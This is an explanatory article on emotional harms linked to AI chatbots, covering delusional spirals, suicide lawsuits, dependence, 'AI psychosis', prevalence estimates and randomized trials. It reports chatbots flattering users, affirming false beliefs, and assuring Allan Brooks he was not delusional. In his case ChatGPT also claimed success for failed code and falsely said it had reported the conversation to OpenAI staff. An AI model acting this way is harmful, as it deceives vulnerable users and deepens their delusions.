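# Protecting the emotional wellbeing of people harmed by AI chatbots

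## What kinds of emotional harm do chatbot users report?

An AI chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. The most popular one, OpenAI's ChatGPT, had 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Most people want help with an email, a recipe or a piece of code, but many also talk about themselves. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which between 24 and 48.7 percent of users had turned to a chatbot for their mental health.

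Some people who talk with chatbots at length report emotional harm, including suicidal thoughts, dependence on the chatbot that displaces their relationships with other people, grief when a company changes it, and false beliefs that led them to lose savings or marriages. Since about 2024, psychiatrists, lawyers, legislators and the chatbot companies have argued over how much of this harm the chatbots cause and what would prevent it.

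### How a chatbot writes a reply

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on books, articles and internet posts to predict the next word in a text. The model writes a reply by predicting a word or part of a word, adding it to the text and predicting again. Some products also search the web or run code while replying, but the prediction step does not check whether a sentence is true.

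Companies turn this predictor into a helpful assistant partly by having people rate its replies, then adjusting the model to make the kinds of reply they liked more likely. Raters reward accuracy when they can recognize it, but they also reward praise. "Users tend to like the models telling them that they're great," said Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, in a New York Times investigation that also ran as DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm the user beyond what the facts warrant. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model within days because the sycophancy had become so blatant.

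A chatbot bases each reply almost entirely on its training and its context, which includes the earlier messages in the conversation and any stored notes about the user. If it has spent two hours praising a user's theory, its next message will most likely be more praise, because advice to get some sleep would fit poorly with the conversation so far. Toner calls chatbots "improv machines," after actors who accept whatever the scene has established and add to it. Starting a new conversation used to remove most of this context. Cross-chat memory now carries information about the user from one conversation to later ones, so a new chat can begin with the old theory already in its context. OpenAI turns this feature on by default.

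ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are general-purpose assistants. A companion chatbot is one that a company builds, or a person uses, as a friend, partner or character. The characters on Character.AI are an example. The boundary depends on use as much as on the product, since someone can use ChatGPT as a search engine for two years and then give it a name and confide in it. Diel and colleagues note that much of the harm described in the literature comes from people using general-purpose assistants outside any mental health product and without a clinician's supervision.

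### The harms people describe

Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 articles and distinguish psychiatric harms (such as delusions and suicidal thoughts), relational harms (such as dependence and withdrawal), and cognitive harms (such as weaker critical thinking in people who hand their work to a chatbot). They separately list failures that can lead to harm, from sycophantic replies to a lack of regulation. Emotional harm includes the psychiatric and relational groups. Users and families mostly describe five kinds of emotional harm, and one person often suffers several.

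Delusions, which are fixed beliefs that do not change despite contrary evidence, have drawn the most attention. In April 2025 Micky Small, a 54-year-old writer in Los Angeles, went to the beach for a sunset date with a fellow writer named Aven, but nobody came. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes her case as one of several delusions among ChatGPT users. Others have become convinced of a spiritual awakening or of the chatbot's consciousness. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which user and chatbot reinforce each other's false beliefs.

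Suicidal crisis is the gravest harm, and much of what the public knows about it comes from lawsuits. *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (Ortutay, 2025) reports on the suit over the death of Amaurie Lacey, one of several such cases after those of the teenagers Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. Lacey's lawyers allege that he went to ChatGPT for help and that it caused addiction and depression and eventually advised him on how to end his life. OpenAI called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. A crisis can also come later, when a person is no longer under the chatbot's influence and takes in what happened.

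Emotional dependence is a need for the chatbot strong enough to cause distress or displace other relationships. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at the University of California, San Francisco, is developing a screening questionnaire for problematic use. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, he distinguishes two things that heavy users may mean by "dependent." Functional dependence is being unable to finish tasks without a chatbot. Relational dependence is preferring the chatbot's company to that of family or friends, or feeling that it understands the user better than anyone else does. Sarma does not regard either as a problem by itself, but a combination of signs may be concerning. In an extreme case described in the magazine profile *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), a relative of the Quebec entrepreneur Étienne Brisson came to believe that he was in love with his AI, and stopped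 eating and sleeping. Sarma describes a less extreme case, in which a colleague's patient who is anxious about her health tells ChatGPT about the same ache twenty times a day. Each answer is sensible and reassuring, but the repetition may be making her anxiety worse.

Users who report other emotional harms often withdraw from other people as well. Joe Alary, 57, of Toronto, believed he was helping ChatGPT build an advanced "AI brain." He lost tens of thousands of dollars and became estranged from his family and friends, according to The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025). The people left behind also say they have been harmed. A man who goes by Dex told NPR that his marriage ended after his wife said she had begun communicating with spirits through ChatGPT, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding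 support from each other* (2026).

Users who report grief often don't think the chatbot harmed them. Milton reports that in the days before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, members of the Reddit group r/MyBoyfriendIsAI held virtual funerals for the GPT-4o partners they expected to lose. OpenAI's decision to change the product hurt them, but people coming out of delusional spirals had reason to want the change, because OpenAI had designed GPT-5 to flatter users less.

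Researchers have written more about dependence than about psychosis, although psychosis gets more headlines. Of the 119 articles that Diel and colleagues reviewed, 36 deal mainly with dependence and seven with psychosis.

### Delusion, psychosis and "AI psychosis"

A delusion is one possible symptom of psychosis. In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, Columbia University psychiatrist Ragy Girgis explains that psychosis means having at least one of four kinds of symptom: delusions, hallucinations (hearing or seeing things that are not there), disorganized behavior and disorganized speech. Delusions can occur in several illnesses, including schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and delusional disorder.

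Clinicians also want to know how firmly a person holds the belief. Girgis describes a scale from 0 to 6 on which only a 6, complete conviction, counts as a full delusion. A score of 3 to 5 is an "attenuated" delusion, in which the person still has some doubt. In his view, the step to 6 matters because doctors can treat a belief held with complete conviction but cannot reverse it, whereas anything less is reversible. He thinks chatbots' replies raise a person's conviction in an unusual idea they already have, rather than creating delusions from nothing.

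Some researchers prefer a name that covers only the belief. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) uses "AI-associated delusions" for persistent false beliefs that develop through sustained interaction with a chatbot, and *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term. The narrower name is prudent because, as Augustin and colleagues point out, nobody has established whether previously healthy people in this state have the disordered thinking that doctors see in schizophrenia.

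"AI psychosis," by contrast, is a popular label, not a diagnosis, for breaks with reality linked to chatbot use. Sarma dislikes the term because it implies that the AI causes the psychosis. Heavy chatbot use might instead be an early symptom, just as taking a lot of showers is an early sign of a manic episode for one of his patients with bipolar disorder. Or the chatbot might worsen or hasten an episode that was coming anyway.

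The label "AI psychosis" also groups unlike cases together. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, says in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that the cases seen in clinics and emergency departments look very different from those in the press. He and two co-authors sort cases by the chatbot's role. It can be a catalyst, when symptoms appear in someone who was healthy before; an amplifier, when it worsens an existing illness; a co-author, when it contributes to a harmful story; or the object of the delusion. A doctor would learn little from the term "AI psychosis" because it would cover both someone with schizophrenia who stops taking medication after talking to a chatbot and a healthy person who suddenly develops a cosmic theory.

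In 2025, a contributor to Psychiatric Times judged it "far too early" to add chatbot disorders to the DSM and the ICD, the two standard manuals of diagnoses, because there were so few systematic studies. The October 2025 commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* goes further and argues that a new diagnosis is unlikely, since people with psychosis have always worked the technology of their day into their delusions. It concedes a gap in this argument, which is that books and films do not converse. Someone who believed the radio was sending them messages had to imagine the kind of messages that a chatbot writes.

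### The case of Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario, gave The New York Times his entire ChatGPT history, which makes his case unusually easy to check. The history ran to more than 3,000 pages, with about 90,000 words by Brooks and over a million by ChatGPT. The reporters read hundreds of pages and used AI systems to summarize and search the rest. Milton's profile adds dates and details about Brooks's family life. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in Brooks's lawsuit, reproduces some of the messages and adds allegations about OpenAI that no court has yet tested.

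According to reporters, Brooks, a father of three, used ChatGPT for about two years much as other people do, and came to trust it. He asked it for recipes, once checked whether shepherd's pie would kill his dog, and sought advice during his divorce.

On May 6, 2025, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number. The conversation started soberly. Then Brooks remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called the remark "incredibly insightful." Toner, who read the exchange for the Times, says the tone turned to flattery here. Milton reports that 36 messages after the first question, ChatGPT wrote that Brooks had "pierced the veil."

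Over the following days, the conversation produced "chronoarithmics," a supposed theory in which numbers change over time. Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence, after the butler he had always joked about hiring. Lawrence's replies applied the theory to logistics and then to cryptography, and included a claim to have broken the encryption that protects banks and governments. Brooks didn't have the training to check this. Terence Tao, a mathematician consulted by the Times, found that the work blurred technical terms with loose everyday meanings. ChatGPT at first wrote real programs, but when these made little progress, its messages contained claims of success anyway.

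Brooks believed he had to prevent a disaster, so he sent messages drafted by ChatGPT to the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and others. Almost nobody answered. ChatGPT told him this was because the findings were so serious, and that surveillance by a security agency was "now probable." Milton describes Brooks peeking through his curtains for a black van.

He had doubts throughout, and The Times counted more than 50 requests for a reality check. On the first night he asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT answered "not even remotely crazy." When he objected that he had never finished high school, it cited Leonardo da Vinci as a precedent. On May 13 he asked whether the chatbot was stuck in a role-playing loop, and it denied this. When his brother feared that he was manic, ChatGPT replied that he was not delusional and gave his requests for peer review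 as one of the reasons, according to a message reproduced in the complaint.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later ran OpenAI's classifiers, programs that label text, on one of Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT. Of the just over 200 ChatGPT messages in that conversation, they flagged about 86 percent for unwavering agreement and 91 percent for affirming that Brooks was unique. Adler notes that the rate varies between conversations, so these figures do not describe the whole three weeks.

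A different chatbot, Gemini, helped Brooks out of his belief, though not at first. When he described his theory to it in mid-May, it replied that he would be an almost unprecedented genius if the theory were viable. He later realized that his prompts had been leading, and on May 24 he asked a neutral, hypothetical question instead. Gemini put the chance that the discovery was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)." He spent half an hour passing each chatbot's messages to the other until ChatGPT conceded.

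The Times reporters attribute Gemini's verdict to its not having seen the earlier conversation. When they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from the middle of Brooks's exchange, both models went along with the story much as ChatGPT had, which supports this explanation. But Milton reports, and the Times does not, that Gemini's first answer was flattering, which suggests that the wording of the question also mattered.

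After conceding, ChatGPT told Brooks that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI's staff for review. Adler found, and OpenAI confirmed, that ChatGPT had no way to do this. Brooks then wrote to the company himself, and a support agent eventually replied that the episode showed "a critical failure in the safeguards."

Most of the evidence of harm to Brooks comes from his own account. He told NPR about suicidal thoughts, shame and embarrassment. In CP24's *Ontario man alleges ChatGPT caused delusions, sues parent company OpenAI* (2025), he said that he was on disability leave and that the experience had ruined his career and reputation. According to Milton, he kept his job through the spiral, found it increasingly hard to concentrate, and resigned at the end of 2025 to work for the Human Line Project, a support group he helped build. The lawsuit also alleges financial harm, but one paragraph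 blames ChatGPT for the loss of "her job and apartment," which fits nothing else in the file about Brooks and looks like a remnant of another plaintiff's complaint.

Clinicians disagree about whether Brooks was psychotic. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat for the Times, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features." She pointed to his sleepless hours, his grandiose ideas and his cannabis use, because cannabis can cause psychosis. Brooks, who had smoked for decades, rejects that explanation. The therapist he began seeing in July told the reporters that he did not think Brooks was psychotic or clinically delusional. Girgis's scale gives the therapist's view some support, because Brooks asked 50 times whether he was wrong and gave up the belief after an afternoon with a second chatbot, so he was probably never fully convinced. Even so, he was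 frightened, barely eating and writing to intelligence agencies.

### Turning points, 2024 to late 2026

- 2024: Sewell Setzer, a Florida teenager who used Character.AI, dies by suicide, and his family sues the company.
- May 2024: OpenAI releases GPT-4o.
- Early 2025: OpenAI extends ChatGPT's memory to past conversations. The Times dates this to February, Brooks's lawyers to April.
- April 2025: OpenAI withdraws a sycophantic update to GPT-4o.
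- May 2025: Brooks's three weeks with "Lawrence."
- August 2025: The Times publishes his story, Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI, and the company releases GPT-5.
- October 2025: OpenAI publishes an estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal planning. California enacts a law on companion chatbots.
- November 2025: Brooks and six other plaintiffs sue OpenAI in California.
- February 2026: Brooks's suit joins a coordinated proceeding in the California courts, as recorded in Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*.
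- March 2026: Researchers post an analysis of more than 390,000 messages from 19 users' chats, the largest study of delusional conversations up to then.
- October 2026: Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center publish a study of patient records in *JAMA Psychiatry*, the subject of Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

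## How common is the harm, and is the chatbot the cause?

Allan Brooks's chat history can't show how many other people have had similar experiences, or whether he would have become unwell that spring without ChatGPT. Researchers have studied these questions using personal reports, hospital records, OpenAI's own traffic and randomized trials. These measure different things, so their percentages are rarely comparable.

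### The 185 reports

From August 2025 to February 2026, the Human Line Project, the support group that Brooks helped build, ran an online form for people to report harm to mental health that they linked to a chatbot. The group removed identifying details and sent the responses to King's College London, where Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 185 of the 237 for *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. They excluded the other 52, mostly duplicates or accounts with too little detail to use. Ninety-five people wrote about themselves, and the other 90 wrote about someone else, usually a close relative or partner.

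Two clinicians read each report and marked what it described, and a third settled their disagreements. They found delusions in 102 reports. In 50 of those, the person reporting said the chatbot had validated the belief. That may be an undercount, since people reporting about a relative often haven't seen the chats. Grandiose beliefs outnumbered persecutory ones 58 to 35, and the most common theme was that the AI was conscious.

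The clinicians counted serious consequences, including isolation in 105 reports, a relationship breakdown in 61, a hospital admission in 39 and a lost job in 31. Four people, all described by others, had died by suicide. Only eight reports mentioned a recovery, but the form did not ask about outcomes systematically, so some people in the other 177 may also have recovered.

The clinicians often disagreed about what they were reading. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, where 0 means they agree no more than chance would produce and 1 means they always agree. The kappa for delusions was only moderate, at 0.52. Short accounts written months later do not always show how firmly someone held a belief. Agreement was lower, at 0.35, on whether the episode was the person's first mental illness. The clinicians counted 83 first episodes, and this number matters most for deciding whether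 chatbots make healthy people ill.

There is a second reason to be careful with those 83. Of the 95 people who wrote about themselves, 52 already had a psychiatric diagnosis, including eight with a psychotic disorder. The form for relatives did not ask about earlier diagnoses, and a relative who sees a first breakdown may not know about depression ten years before.

None of this can show how common the harm is. Estimating the risk to users requires the number of people harmed and the number who used a chatbot, and a web form provides neither. The people who fill it in have heard of the group, believe a chatbot hurt them and are well enough to write. Those who used a chatbot for a year and felt fine had no reason to respond. The figure "delusions in 55 percent" therefore applies only to the reports, not to chatbot users in general. Morrin and colleagues present their results as an early warning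 signal and say they do not estimate prevalence or establish cause.

They also noticed that most of the harms with a known date began between April and September 2025, shortly after OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory and around the time of the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The timing suggests that these changes may have contributed, but the form opened in August 2025, so people would mostly have reported harms from the previous few months anyway. The chief executive of the Human Line Project co-wrote the paper, and two of the King's psychiatrists receive OpenAI funding for other research.

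### What psychiatric records add

Aarhus University's *New research* summarizes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark. The search was led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist who had suggested in 2023 that chatbots could worsen delusions. His team searched clinicians' notes from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot," "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings supplied by ChatGPT, and found 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes and judged that 38 of these patients had used a chatbot in a way compatible with harm to their mental health. Eleven of the 38 cases mainly concerned delusions, six concerned suicidal thoughts or self-harm and five concerned eating disorders. In 32 patients the notes described apparently constructive uses, such as making sense of symptoms or easing loneliness.

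Thirty-eight patients are about 0.07 percent of the total. Østergaard calls this "the tip of the iceberg" because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and recorded only what came up. He is probably right that many cases went unrecorded. However, "compatible with harm" is a loose standard, and some of the 38 might have been just as ill without a chatbot. The figure could therefore undercount risky use but overcount actual harm. The number of such notes also rose over time, and Østergaard attributes this partly to staff becoming more aware of the technology.

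A larger American study used a stricter definition. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept the 73 patients who had a diagnosed psychotic disorder and whose notes mentioned AI. Raters judged that chatbot use had worsened the psychosis in 28 of them. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used a chatbot for something unrelated, such as finding recipes.

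Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 who had used a chatbot without harm. Bergson and colleagues conclude that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. The difference could also arise because doctors ask more about a patient's recent life when the psychosis is new, and so hear more about chatbots. Twenty-five of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before.

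Bergson and colleagues also point out that 24 of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. At least part of that imbalance is to be expected, because 23 of the study's 40 months came after the release and chatbot use was growing throughout.

### OpenAI's estimates, in numbers of people

OpenAI can see conversations that hospitals don't record. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the percentage of users who show signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), so 0.01% of users is about 80,000 people.

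| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one kind of sign, so adding the rows together would count them more than once. The total could be anywhere from 1.2 million people a week, if the groups overlapped completely, to almost 3 million, if they didn't overlap at all.

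These are estimates of what people write to ChatGPT, not of how it affects them. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a suicide plan may have made the plan long before opening the app, and the conversation may help or hurt. OpenAI notes that any user base this large will include people in distress. Only the third row covers something that could not exist without the chatbot, which is attachment to it, and even there OpenAI is looking for potential signs that the attachment is interfering with a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

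Detection errors matter a great deal when what you're detecting is so rare. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its system wrongly flagged one healthy user in every 2,000, those 400,000 people would make up most of the number in the first row. The system also misses people, and OpenAI did not publish how often it makes either mistake. The company also warned that the estimates could change significantly as its methods improve.

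A weekly number is also hard to turn into a yearly one. The yearly figure would be 560,000 if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, but many millions if it were different people each week.

For this reason, the agreement that Bergson and colleagues see between their result and OpenAI's isn't very reassuring. They found 0.013 percent of patients in more than three years of hospital notes. OpenAI found signs in 0.07 percent of users and 0.01 percent of messages in a week. The 0.013 percent is a share of patients and the 0.01 percent is a share of messages, and nothing about either study gives a reason to expect them to match.

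### How many first episodes would happen anyway?

People become psychotic for the first time every day, and many of them now use ChatGPT. How many ChatGPT users would have a first psychotic episode in a year if chatbots had no effect on anyone's mind?

If 27 in every 100,000 people develop a first psychosis each year, about 216,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would have a first psychotic episode each year, or a little over 4,000 a week, even if chatbots caused none of the episodes. That rate is a common approximate figure for the general population, but it varies widely with age, place and the definition of a case. Halving it gives 108,000 episodes a year, and doubling it gives 432,000. The true figure for ChatGPT may well be toward the upper end of this range because, as *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* notes, psychotic illness usually emerges at the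 ages when people use AI most heavily.

The number of known cases is weak evidence that chatbots cause psychosis. Even if ChatGPT had no effect, about 4,000 of its users would be expected to have a first psychotic episode in a single week. The 83 apparent first illnesses in the Human Line reports are about 2 percent of that number. All 4,000 people would have a chat history, and many must have told ChatGPT what they were starting to believe. A journalist or lawyer looking for people who became psychotic while using a chatbot would therefore find them even if chatbots were harmless.

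But the same arithmetic also makes it hard to declare chatbots safe. If they raised the rate of first psychosis by 5 percent, 10,800 more people a year would develop it, far more than all the cases in the reports and records above. No one at a clinic would notice, because a psychiatrist who used to see twenty new patients a year would see twenty-one.

The calculation can also be compared, cautiously, with OpenAI's figure of 560,000, which covers everyone with possible signs in a given week, including people who have been ill for decades. In the Human Line reports, symptoms had typically lasted four months. If first episodes showed up in people's chats for about that long, roughly 72,000 users would be having one at any time. Relapses, mania and false alarms could easily account for the rest, and so could an effect of the chatbot, but outsiders cannot tell how much each contributes.

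However, chance explains only the timing of cases, such as why a man might become psychotic during a month in which he used ChatGPT, and not why the transcripts show the chatbot telling him he was right.

### Trials on ordinary users

Loneliness and attachment are common enough to study by experiment, so there is better evidence on whether chatbots cause them. In a randomized trial, researchers assign people to conditions at random, so later differences between the groups are probably due to the conditions and not to the kind of person who would choose each one.

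*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best known trial, by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

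That result does not show that ChatGPT makes people lonely. The trial randomly assigned whether people typed or spoke and what they talked about, but not how long they used the chatbot, and lonely people may use it longer. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Loneliness and socializing both fell slightly across the whole group, and Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season could be responsible for both.

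Even the comparison between voice and text is less reliable than it looks. Voice users were less dependent than text users who had spent the same amount of time, but the voices led people to spend more time, so matching on time partly undoes the random assignment. Participants also spent little time with ChatGPT. The average was just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under half an hour, far less than the people in the Human Line reports who chatted through most of their waking hours.

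Later trials fixed some of these weaknesses. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how hard the chatbot tried to befriend people. The researchers made an open model, Llama 3.1, more or less warm by adjusting its internal activity along a single direction. They gave five versions to 2,028 British adults, who had short conversations every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation.

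The friendlier versions caused more attachment. People felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Yet they found the chatbot less engaging as the weeks went on. Kirk and colleagues were most concerned about participants who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. This pattern in questionnaire scores resembles the early stages of dependence, but it is not a diagnosis. The researchers estimate that one more person showed it for every 23 who talked to a friendly version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional.

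The friendliness of the chatbot made no measurable difference to people's mental or social health over the month. People who discussed emotional matters did end up in slightly worse emotional health than people who debated British politics. They were no worse off, though, than the group with a single conversation, so Kirk and colleagues suspect a missed benefit and not an injury. (The two groups came from the same pool, but not by lot.)

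Sycophancy also does social harm. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,364 people discuss personal problems every other day for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with none. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They spent no less time with other people, but the standard by which they judged those people seems to have changed, because the sycophantic chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as their friends did.

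Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, reversed the usual design by taking the chatbot away. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day, and enforced this with a browser extension. The two-week group became less lonely by a tenth of a standard deviation, a small change, and met more people in person. The difference remained two weeks after the break ended. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of ChatGPT. Emotional state and general well-being did not measurably change.

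This is the most direct evidence so far that ordinary chatbot use leaves people with somewhat less company, and it comes from people who mainly used ChatGPT for work and errands. It also casts doubt on the popular reading of the MIT result, that long daily sessions cause loneliness. If they did, heavy users should have gained most from the break, but the benefit was unrelated to daily time and greater for people who had used ChatGPT for more months or years. However, more people dropped out of the one-day group than the two-week group, although the result held up when Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this. Every participant had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which a truly dependent user would probably refuse to do.

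Not every trial finds an effect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a three-week experiment in which 183 people either talked daily to a companion chatbot or played word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and at a follow-up a month later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Other trials report benefits. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with AI to less human contact and, through that, to lower well-being, but the link may partly reflect unhappy people looking for company.

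The trials show that how a company designs a chatbot can change how attached people become to it and how they feel about their friends. The average changes over a few weeks are small, but a few people could be badly hurt without changing the average much. The trials are nearly useless for studying psychosis because, at the rate assumed above, researchers would have to run the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues about 24 times to expect one case of first psychosis by chance.

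### Three explanations for psychosis among chatbot users

Suppose a man talks to a chatbot for ten hours a day and comes to believe that he has a divine mission. The chatbot may have started his illness by encouraging an idea he would otherwise have dropped. It may have worsened an existing illness, turning a half-belief into a conviction. Or he may have been becoming manic anyway, and the mania led him to talk to the chatbot for so long.

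More than one of these can be true of the same man. Early mania might keep him up all night with the chatbot, whose agreement then makes the mania worse. Still, the explanations make different predictions:

- If chatbots start psychosis, new cases should be more frequent among users than among similar non-users, including people with no earlier signs of illness.
- If chatbots worsen psychosis, then among people who are already unwell, conviction should rise after the chatbot agrees with them and ease when they stop or switch to a less agreeable model.
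- If illness drives the use, heavy use should begin *after* the first symptoms, and taking the chatbot away should change little.

The raters who reviewed the Vanderbilt records came closest to sorting real patients this way, using the categories that Torous and his co-authors proposed. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients, had been the object of the delusion in six, and had been a catalyst for symptoms in only three, all previously healthy. One patient fitted no category.

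This is compatible with the King's College analysis, in which first illnesses outnumbered relapses by 83 to 21, because a first episode isn't necessarily sudden. Psychosis often builds for months before anyone calls a doctor. Seventeen of the Vanderbilt patients were in their first episode, and the raters judged the chatbot to be a catalyst in at most three cases. So in at least 14 of those first episodes, as far as the raters could tell, the chatbot had not started the trouble. A relative filling in a web form may report that a healthy person fell ill after using a chatbot, while a psychiatrist taking a history may learn of earlier symptoms, such as months of poor sleep.

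The Vanderbilt result therefore favors the view that chatbot use worsens psychosis more often than it starts it, though the 18 to 3 count overstates the difference. Bergson and colleagues put patients in this group only if chatbot use had worsened their psychosis, so a finding of worsening was partly built into the selection. The raters also worked from notes by doctors who had themselves guessed at the chatbot's role. If a patient's heavy use was only a symptom of psychosis, both the doctor and the rater could have mistaken it for a cause.

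Single cases can be more informative when examined closely. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose mania followed drug use. The chatbot had endorsed the patient's delusions and may have made treatment harder, but the clinicians regarded it as one of several factors and not the primary cause. Brooks's case suggests a larger role for the chatbot. His belief collapsed once Gemini contradicted it, as one would expect if ChatGPT's agreement had been sustaining it. But he was also using cannabis and lacking sleep, so other causes can't be ruled out.

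The explanation that illness drives chatbot use has had the least direct study, although it is plausible and would be fairly easy to test. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed people about their risk of psychosis and their use of AI. A survey that measures both on the same day can establish whether they are associated, but not which came first. To determine the order, researchers need to compare dated chat logs from before, during and after an episode with a clinician's account of when the symptoms began. The logs of 19 users that researchers analyzed in 2026 are dated, but they come from people who had already reported harm.

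*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or even exacerbate psychosis. Neither has been proved, but it is still reasonable to think that chatbots probably worsen psychosis in some people, because the transcripts show the mechanism and two separate hospital systems have recorded cases that fit it. The evidence that chatbots make healthy people psychotic is much weaker, consisting of three patients in Tennessee and a set of reports on which trained readers could barely agree. But the risk of worsening an existing illness is enough reason to advise caution. Østergaard accepts that his study does not prove cause, but thinks there is already enough evidence to advise people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be careful.

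No chatbot study has yet had enough participants to settle the stronger claim. If chatbots doubled the rate of first psychosis, a study that followed 100,000 users and 100,000 similar non-users for a year would probably detect it, with about 54 cases among users and 27 among non-users. If chatbots raised the rate by a fifth, each group would need about 1.6 million people. A national health register could supply that many. Finding similar non-users would be harder, because non-users are becoming scarce, as Zhao and colleagues point out, and increasingly differ from everyone else.

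Changes to the product could help researchers tell whether chatbots make people ill or ill people simply chat more. When OpenAI expands ChatGPT's memory or replaces a sycophantic model, the change reaches healthy and unhealthy users at about the same time. A jump in psychiatric admissions just afterwards could not be the result of ill people choosing to chat more. To look for one, researchers would need weekly admissions data, which hospitals already have, and the exact dates of each change in each country, which OpenAI has.

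## What do chatbots do that makes the harm worse?

Some people who were harmed have given their chat logs to researchers. In these logs, chatbots agree with people far too readily. The logs also suggest that once a chatbot has endorsed a delusion, its own earlier messages make it likely to do so again.

### The feedback loop

Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes how a delusional spiral typically develops. Broken into steps, it goes like this:

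1. The user floats an unusual idea, perhaps only as a question.
2. The chatbot affirms the idea and enlarges it. When one user suggested that an AI's inability to feel stillness might keep it from being sentient, the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy."
3. The user returns with a stronger version. Having heard that the idea is important, they ask what else follows from it, or whom they should tell.
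4. The whole exchange, including the chatbot's own praise, becomes context for the next reply, and the loop starts again.

A friend would usually interrupt this at the second step, by disagreeing or just by getting bored. A chatbot is available all night.

Harmful beliefs and attachments sometimes start with something the chatbot wrote. In the Stanford logs, one user's belief that they could see into the future began with a mistake the chatbot made when explaining physics. Another user asked for mind-blowing insights about reality, and the chatbot offered "Stillness Wave Theory," which the user then developed with it. A third was writing a screenplay and had the chatbot play one of the characters. The chatbot produced love letters, and the user fell in love with it.

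The Decoder reports on a simulation in which sycophancy could draw even an idealized, perfectly rational user into a spiral. The simulation reduces a person's beliefs to a single yes-or-no question, so it shows that such a spiral is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens.

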